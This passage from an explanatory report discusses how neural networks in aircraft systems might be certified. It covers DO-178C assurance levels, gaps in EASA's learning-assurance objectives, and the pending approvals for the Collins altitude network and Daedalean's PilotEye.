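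Both can be true because the standards are less demanding at lower levels. Neural networks make condition-by-condition test coverage meaningless, but DO-178C requires that coverage only at level A. At level D, the standard requires no coverage of the code's structure. Christensen and colleagues cite several demonstrations that existing processes can work up to level C, including one for recognising runway signs. They conclude that higher levels need methods designed for AI. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for the systems that authorities are prepared to consider now.

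### Is the list complete?

Nobody has shown that meeting all of EASA's objectives guarantees that a component is safe, or proved that the three Overarching Properties are sufficient. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) reports the more basic criticism that developers can check some of the objectives only by experiment and can't verify others at all. The theoretical version of LM-04 is probably one of those they can't verify when the network is large.

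According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), another gap is that EASA gives little guidance on turning assumptions about how the system will operate into requirements on the data and the network. Pai's calculation for the No Entry signs is one attempt to do this for accuracy, but it assumes that mistakes are independent.

EASA partly guards against missing requirements by making developers report any new requirement they discover during training to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who examine what it means for the system. This can catch an omission that somebody notices, but it can't show that no others remain.

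### Can proof replace control of the process?

EASA already accepts a limited version of Delseny and colleagues' idea that full proof at the end could make some earlier steps unnecessary. Under LM-03, developers have to qualify the computers and software they use for training only to the extent that they rely on them as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on them as little as possible. EASA similarly says that an AI tool an organisation uses in its work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

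Safety nets are the best candidates for relying more on property checks. Earlier work that Christensen and colleagues describe treats the collision-avoidance table as the formal specification, so a system that agrees with every entry has passed an exhaustive test of its requirements. Evidence that the developers chose a sensible learning rate would add almost nothing. The authority would still have to examine how the designers produced the table and how the system behaves between its entries.

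The main evidence for a runway detector is a test on images, and the result means little unless the authority knows where the images came from and who labelled them. Strong evidence about the finished model can therefore justify less scrutiny of the training settings, but not of the data used to produce that evidence. Although the FAA's list of characteristics is about the finished model, it also includes data completeness.

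### What has anyone approved?

The FAA has approved a method of showing that the Collins network complies at level D, and the method applies to several FAA equipment standards. This sets a precedent for certifying such networks, but approving a product that contains the network is a separate step.

The Swiss company Daedalean chose a harder case with PilotEye, which finds other aircraft in camera images, and Ailumina Vista, a related product that does the same for helicopters. AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking approval for both at level C, that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. As of October 2025, no authority had certified any safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The aerospace company Destinus has since bought Daedalean, and neither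 product's approval seems to have been announced by early December 2026.

PilotEye would be a more informative precedent than the altitude network. It has to recognise aircraft in images, so its developers have no conventional algorithm to compare it with. The authorities would therefore have to decide how much evidence about data, generalisation and robustness is enough for level C.
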